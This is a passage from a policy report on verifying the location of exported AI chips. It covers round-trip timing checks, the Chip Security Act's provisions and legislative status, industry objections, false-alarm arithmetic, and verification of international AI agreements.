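In a random return request, BIS would pick a chip's serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check and return it. Avellar and Grunewald think this would add little to the work data centres already do to replace faulty chips. At one US supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. A smuggler could fly a single chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur within 48 hours, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from the wrong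 country.

A landmark can check every chip every day, but someone with a copied key can defeat the check. A copied key is not enough to satisfy a return request, because the owner has to hand over the chip itself, but such requests reach only a handful of chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using timing as a continuous first check, with video or a visit when something looks wrong. With so few officers in Asia, timing would mainly help BIS decide where to send them.

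### What the Chip Security Act would require

Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and three months later Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a longer version as an amendment.

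Under that version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable. A US company would also have to certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
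- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark, using secure software or firmware.
- Any other mechanism or combination that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Secretary adds. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Commerce could therefore require timing in Malaysia and accept audits in Germany. It could also choose audits and company statements everywhere, so the Act could become law without any landmarks going into service.

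Commerce would first have to study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. It would have to propose rules within 270 days and issue final ones within a year. If the president signed the Act on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would fall in late July, in late September and at the end of December 2027.

The requirement would apply when someone exports or re-exports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. It wouldn't cover a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays with the same owner, although Commerce could still verify where such chips are and keep a record of their locations and users.

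Huizenga's text states that nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, and gives two examples, a kill switch and *geofencing* (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area). People often describe this as a ban on kill switches, but the provision doesn't forbid Nvidia to build either one, and a separate clause preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws. The Act also doesn't direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware. That suits round-trip timing, because chips with device keys may need only new firmware.

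### How the text changed

congress.wiki reproduces the bill as introduced, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July of that year, marks up the first changes. The table compares the original with Huizenga's version.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | "Implement location verification" | Reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
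| Accepted methods | No list | Audits, company statements, timing or others |
| When companies must report | When they have credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has the wrong user or shows signs of tampering | Possibly whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a destination of concern |
| Topics for further study | Tampering, checks on what chips compute, and ways to alter smuggled chips | Tampering and other ways to prevent unauthorised use |

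The new aim suits timing better, because an exclusion test can meet it without finding a chip's exact location.

The reporting rule could matter even more. Under the 2025 text, a company had to report only if it came across credible information about a problem, so a company with little information had little to report. Under the 2026 text, Commerce could require a report when a check fails to clear a chip, after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. That would put the burden of passing on the company, as an exclusion test requires. But Commerce could leave this duty out, because under the text the final rule "may" include it.

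Other changes weaken the requirement. It now applies only "to the extent consistent with" Commerce's own recommendations in its report to Congress. The Secretary could also waive it after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export powers haven't solved the problem of competing foreign chips. Congress would get 30 days' notice of a waiver, with a quantitative justification.

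In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the word "periodic" in the audit provision and argues that visits must be random or at very short notice. She writes that she has no legal experience, but the staged inspections in the Super Micro case support her point. Commerce could fix the problem in its rules, since a periodic audit doesn't have to follow a fixed timetable.

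### Where the bill stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, the Act was close to becoming law but had not passed. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and that the Act and two related chip bills had changed very little.

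Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and negotiators had not released its final text. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one looked likely to pass. But as Eastland notes, the White House often lobbies for final changes at this stage, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a different chip measure removed from that year's bill.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), support had grown in November, when a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive led members of both parties to demand tighter controls. Nvidia had also begun requiring some foreign cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence before the final text came out. Because Nvidia has told Congress it can track chips, it will find it harder to argue that a law requiring tracking is unworkable.

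### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's own staff told him something different. He told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this," but that they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster has a stake in the bill, but he also has relevant expertise. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that he worked as a particle physicist and designed several computer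 chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that Nvidia has also called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The Fund objects to trade associations' demand that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect. Nobody can validate a system worldwide without deploying it worldwide, so the demand would block the Act indefinitely.

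Foster's account and the H100 prototype are good reasons to doubt that location verification is "infeasible". The objection that it is "untested" is harder to dismiss, since nobody has published error rates for AI chips or the time a chip takes to sign one challenge. Nvidia or Commerce could settle this without a global trial. They could time a few thousand chips at known sites in Malaysia, Japan and Taiwan, and measure both the false alarm rate and the signing time within weeks. The Act would require Commerce to conduct a study, but the study doesn't have to include such a trial.

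### Security, privacy and foreign customers

In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington group that opposes encryption backdoors, argues that the Act could make chips less secure. It compares the Act to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Clipper would have let officials with legal authority decrypt people's calls. Only one commercial phone used it, and political support collapsed as people recognised the danger of deliberately weakening security.

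The comparison with Clipper is weak for a timed signature, because Clipper gave the government a way to read private messages, while a chip that signs a random number reveals its identity and rough location. The more practical danger is a flaw in the new firmware or in the opening the owner makes in the data centre's firewall. An attacker who found such a flaw could use it on every chip that runs the firmware.

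Huizenga's text offers some protection, since it doesn't direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The July 2025 draft didn't have the word "meaningfully", so the newer version leaves room for small added risks. Designers can limit these risks by blocking the location function from the chip's data and letting outside experts inspect the code.

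The technology trade group ITI raises a privacy objection in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. An earlier version of the bill mentioned "workload verification methods", ways to check what a chip is computing. ITI argues that even hinting at such a requirement would worsen foreign customers' fears about US technology. Huizenga's version no longer mentions workload verification, and it would require Commerce to explain how its rules would apply in countries with privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders.

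Timing measurements reveal little, but the record that Commerce could keep would list the location and current user of every covered chip. A foreign company might reasonably worry about who could see that list, since it would show how much computing power each company had. Audits also need an inventory, so they raise the same concern.

ITI also warns that customers could turn to other suppliers. It calls allies' doubts about US technology unfounded, but reports that some countries want to replace US software with open-source alternatives and that others have banned government use of certain US products. Countries that accept the location checks might be able to buy more chips, because the bill would require Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. Nobody has measured how many customers would leave over a location check. For now, the bill's main safeguards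 against losing them are the annual study of foreign competitors and the power to waive the rules.

Nvidia objects more broadly that the problem is too small to matter. In an October 2026 statement to MIT Technology Review, reported by Infobae, the company called the diversion found by authorities and the press insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. That covers only detected cases. Tavenner cites an estimate that the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 amount to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

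### What silence justifies

Neither a late reply nor a missing one rules out the chip being in a restricted country. A late reply does show that the chip's key is still in use somewhere, whereas a chip that doesn't reply might be in China, in storage or broken.

Chips may stop replying for many ordinary reasons. An owner may switch off servers to save power, keep some chips as spares or lose an internet connection. One missing reply is therefore a reason to try again and perhaps to ask the owner about it. The pattern across a site is more informative. At the replacement rate from the US supercomputing centre, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. If 1,000 stopped replying in one month and didn't start again, ordinary faults would be unlikely to explain it, although a new type of chip might fail much more often than that centre's did.

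At that point, BIS could ask the owner to produce some of the chips, on video or through return requests, and could stop approving new sales until the owner did. Criminal charges would need evidence of what happened to the chips, such as shipping records or a witness. Avellar and Grunewald likewise describe all their methods as ways to detect violations, which officials must confirm before they punish anyone.

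Some data centres keep their chips off the internet for security. The Act's supporters say these sites could be audited instead. A smuggler could exploit this exception by declaring a site offline and leaving its racks empty, so the regulator should inspect offline sites more often. It could also require owners to declare that a site will be offline before they buy the chips, because a site that goes offline shortly after a large delivery is more suspicious than one that was built that way.

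A shell company expects its chips to miss their location checks and plans to disappear before they do. With a deadline for the first reply, the regulator would at least learn quickly that a shipment was missing and who had sold it. If chips normally start work within three months of delivery, a four-month deadline would let the regulator learn of the loss before the same reseller had placed many more orders. However, the chips would still be in China, and under the Act nobody could switch them off.

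Foster wants to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. This was part of his original plan in 2025, and he told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a similar law in 2027. Each advanced processor would have to verify a licence before it could connect. A smuggled chip would then be worth little unless someone defeated the lock, so the check would protect against shell companies too. Mistakes would do much more harm, because an honest company whose chips failed a check could lose the use of them, rather than having to answer questions as it would under the Chip Security Act. Foreign governments would also have more reason to fear that Washington could turn off their data centres.

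### How many flagged chips would be smuggled

Even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest chips than smuggled ones, because most chips are honest. Consider a regulator that checks 100,000 exported chips, and assume the following:

- Owners have diverted 1% of the chips, or 1,000.
- Every diverted chip fails or stays silent.
- The false alarm rate is 2%, so 2% of the other 99,000 chips also fail or stay silent. That is 1,980 chips.

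The regulator flags 2,980 chips, and 1,000 of them are really missing. The share of real cases is

1,000 / (1,000 + 1,980) ≈ 34%

About two flags in three are false. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Chips diverted | False alarm rate | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 1,980 | 34% |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
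| 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 49,500 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 5,000 | 1,900 | 72% |

A false-alarm rate of 2% is at the low end of what Abdou and colleagues measured with ordinary computers, and 50% is close to IAPS's guess for a strict light-speed test with few landmarks. At 50%, the flags would be nearly useless. Adding landmarks to lower the rate would probably cost less than investigating 49,500 honest chips.

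If failures were independent of one another, a second test would leave only about 40 of the 1,980 false alarms, and 96% of the remaining flags would be real. Independence is roughly true of failures from brief congestion, but not of those from a bad internet route.

Grouping the flags by site would usually help more. Suppose the 100,000 chips are split evenly among 100 data centres, and one owner has sold all 1,000 of its chips. If honest failures are scattered at random, each of the other sites has about 20 flagged chips, while the guilty site has 1,000. If honest failures come from bad routes that affect whole sites, about two honest sites fail completely, as does the guilty one. Even a small agency could inspect about three sites.

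A smuggler who knows this would take a few chips from many places. If each of the 100 sites had lost ten chips, each would show about 30 flags instead of the expected 20. Random failures typically move an honest site's count by four or five either way, so 30 would be suspicious but not conclusive. Checking the same chips over several weeks would better distinguish diversion from random failure, because diverted chips keep failing and the other flagged chips mostly pass later checks.

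The calculation also assumes that no diverted chip passes the location check. Copied keys would reduce the number of real flags but not the number of false ones. If owners had copied the keys of half the diverted chips, 500 of the 2,480 flags (20%) would be real, and the other 500 diverted chips would pass the check.

### Chips that stay put and work for someone else

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a chip if it can rent one. Some Chinese AI firms rent computing power from overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard. A chip in Malaysia that trains a model for a customer in Beijing passes every location test without anyone faking its location, because the landmark measures the distance to the chip, not to the customer.

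Stricter location checks could even make renting chips more common, because they would make smuggling riskier without affecting the risk of renting. Renting has to be covered by separate rules. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce require licences for remote use of chips if it found a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

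To enforce these rules, officials have to know who the customers are and how much computing power each uses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest stricter identity checks on buyers and audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to their customers, but they rate both as only moderately effective. A location check would help the auditors confirm that the chips in a provider's accounts are in its data centre.

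### Verifying agreements between states

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that methods developed for export control could later help monitor international agreements on AI. Governments might, for example, agree to limit the training of very capable systems and want proof that others are complying. Using round-trip timing to detect smuggling first would show how often it fails before anyone relied on it for a treaty.

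Verifying location would be harder under a treaty, because the suspected owner would be a government or a company that a government protects. IAPS would place such an owner in its openly adversarial class. Even a threshold based on the speed of light wouldn't help if the government's laboratories extracted keys from the chips.

Unlike an export-control regulator, the parties also couldn't keep all their landmarks in friendly countries. If China declared that certain chips were in a data centre in Beijing, the other parties couldn't confirm this from a landmark in Seoul, about 950 km away, because any circle around Seoul that includes Beijing also includes a large part of north-eastern China. They would need landmarks in or near Beijing, and might have to guard these machines themselves or inspect them regularly for tampering.

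Both sides would also need to trust the keys. China would have to accept Nvidia's word about which Nvidia chips were genuine, and the United States would face the same problem with Chinese chips. Each government might want to test samples of the other's chips and watch the manufacturer install the keys.

Even with sound keys and landmarks, timing can check only the chips on the list. It would miss a secret data centre, because nobody would expect a reply from one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced a similar problem because in its early years it relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The IAEA then began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

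For AI, that wider range could include chip production records, satellite images and electricity use, which might reveal a large undeclared data centre. Timing would help show that declared chips were still in place and hadn't gone to a secret site. If a government blocked the landmarks, the other parties would notice within hours, but they would need other evidence to find out what it was doing with the chips.
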